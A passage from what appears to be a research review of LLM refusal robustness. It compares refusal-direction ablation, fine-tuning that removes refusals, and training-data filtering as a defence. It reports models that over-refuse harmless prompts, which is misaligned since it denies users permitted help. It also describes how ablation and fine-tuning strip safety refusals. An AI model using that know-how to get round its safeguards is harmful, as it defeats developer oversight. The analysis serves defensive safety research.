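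Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining the ingredients spreads the signs of danger across more of the model's activations, but they didn't measure that spread, and they tested each version on only 50 harmful requests. As they describe the method, they centred the harmful and harmless activations separately before looking for the main direction of variation. This removes the difference between the two averages, which defines the refusal direction. Refusal may therefore have survived in some versions because they ablated the wrong direction. The same doubt applies to Qwen3-14B, which lost no refusals in their test, although Winninger also found that model hard to change.

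### Leaving out the knowledge

All these defences depend on the model refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filtered text about biology with dangerous uses out of the training data, so that the model never learned much of it. The filtered models did poorly on proxy tests of the ability to help with biological threats, while their general abilities were unaffected. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning designed to restore the missing ability.

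Those tests used different models and measures from the 100-step comparison, so comparing the results can't give an exact ratio. There is still reason to expect a large gap, because fine-tuning that removes refusal only has to make the model give information it has already learned, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to train it on the subject itself. In that sense, filtering comes close to what Arditi called depth.

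This is compatible with the finding in *Safety Pretraining* that training on only safe text increased risk, because the two studies removed different things and measured different outcomes. *Deep Ignorance* removed specialised knowledge and tested whether the model had it, while *Safety Pretraining* removed unsafe text in general and tested whether the model complied with harmful requests. A model that has hardly encountered fraud may be worse at recognising a fraudulent request, but it can still write the persuasive letter the request calls for.

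For the same reason, filtering can't replace refusal everywhere. It suits harms that require rare technical knowledge, but harassment and scams mostly require ordinary fluency, which developers can't leave out of the training data. A filtered model might also be able to use dangerous information from the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering worked well alongside circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests.

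A model that can't answer because the relevant information was filtered out of its training data isn't refusing. Filtering is therefore not evidence about whether refusal is shallow, even though it may protect people better than refusal does.

### Grounding and removal compared

If grounding and ease of removal are separate properties, refusals could have any combination of the two. The table lists the best example of each combination, counting only removal by ablation.

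| | Ablation removes it easily | It largely survives ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly grounded | OLMo 2 1B, trained to refuse harmless chemistry questions with a single opening | Llama-3.2-1B after latent adversarial training, which refuses most harmless prompts |
| Well grounded | No clear example, though Llama 3 8B has some of the features | No documented example |

Both cells in the top row have an example, so a refusal with poor grounds can be easy or hard to remove.

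An example for the bottom row is harder to find. Ablating the refusal direction nearly eliminates refusal in Llama 3 8B. Zhao and colleagues found that this model judges harm separately from refusal, but that judgement missed too many unsafe prompts for the model's refusals to count as well grounded. There is better evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku takes relevant intermediate steps before refusing, but nobody appears to have published an ablation of its refusal direction.

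Brugere and colleagues' defended Qwen2.5 7B is a reasonable candidate for the last cell, since its refusals survive ablation and it answers most harmless prompts. Researchers would still have to test whether those refusals depend on the harm in a request rather than its wording. Without examples in the bottom row, they can't rule out that well-grounded refusals tend to be harder to remove than poorly grounded ones.
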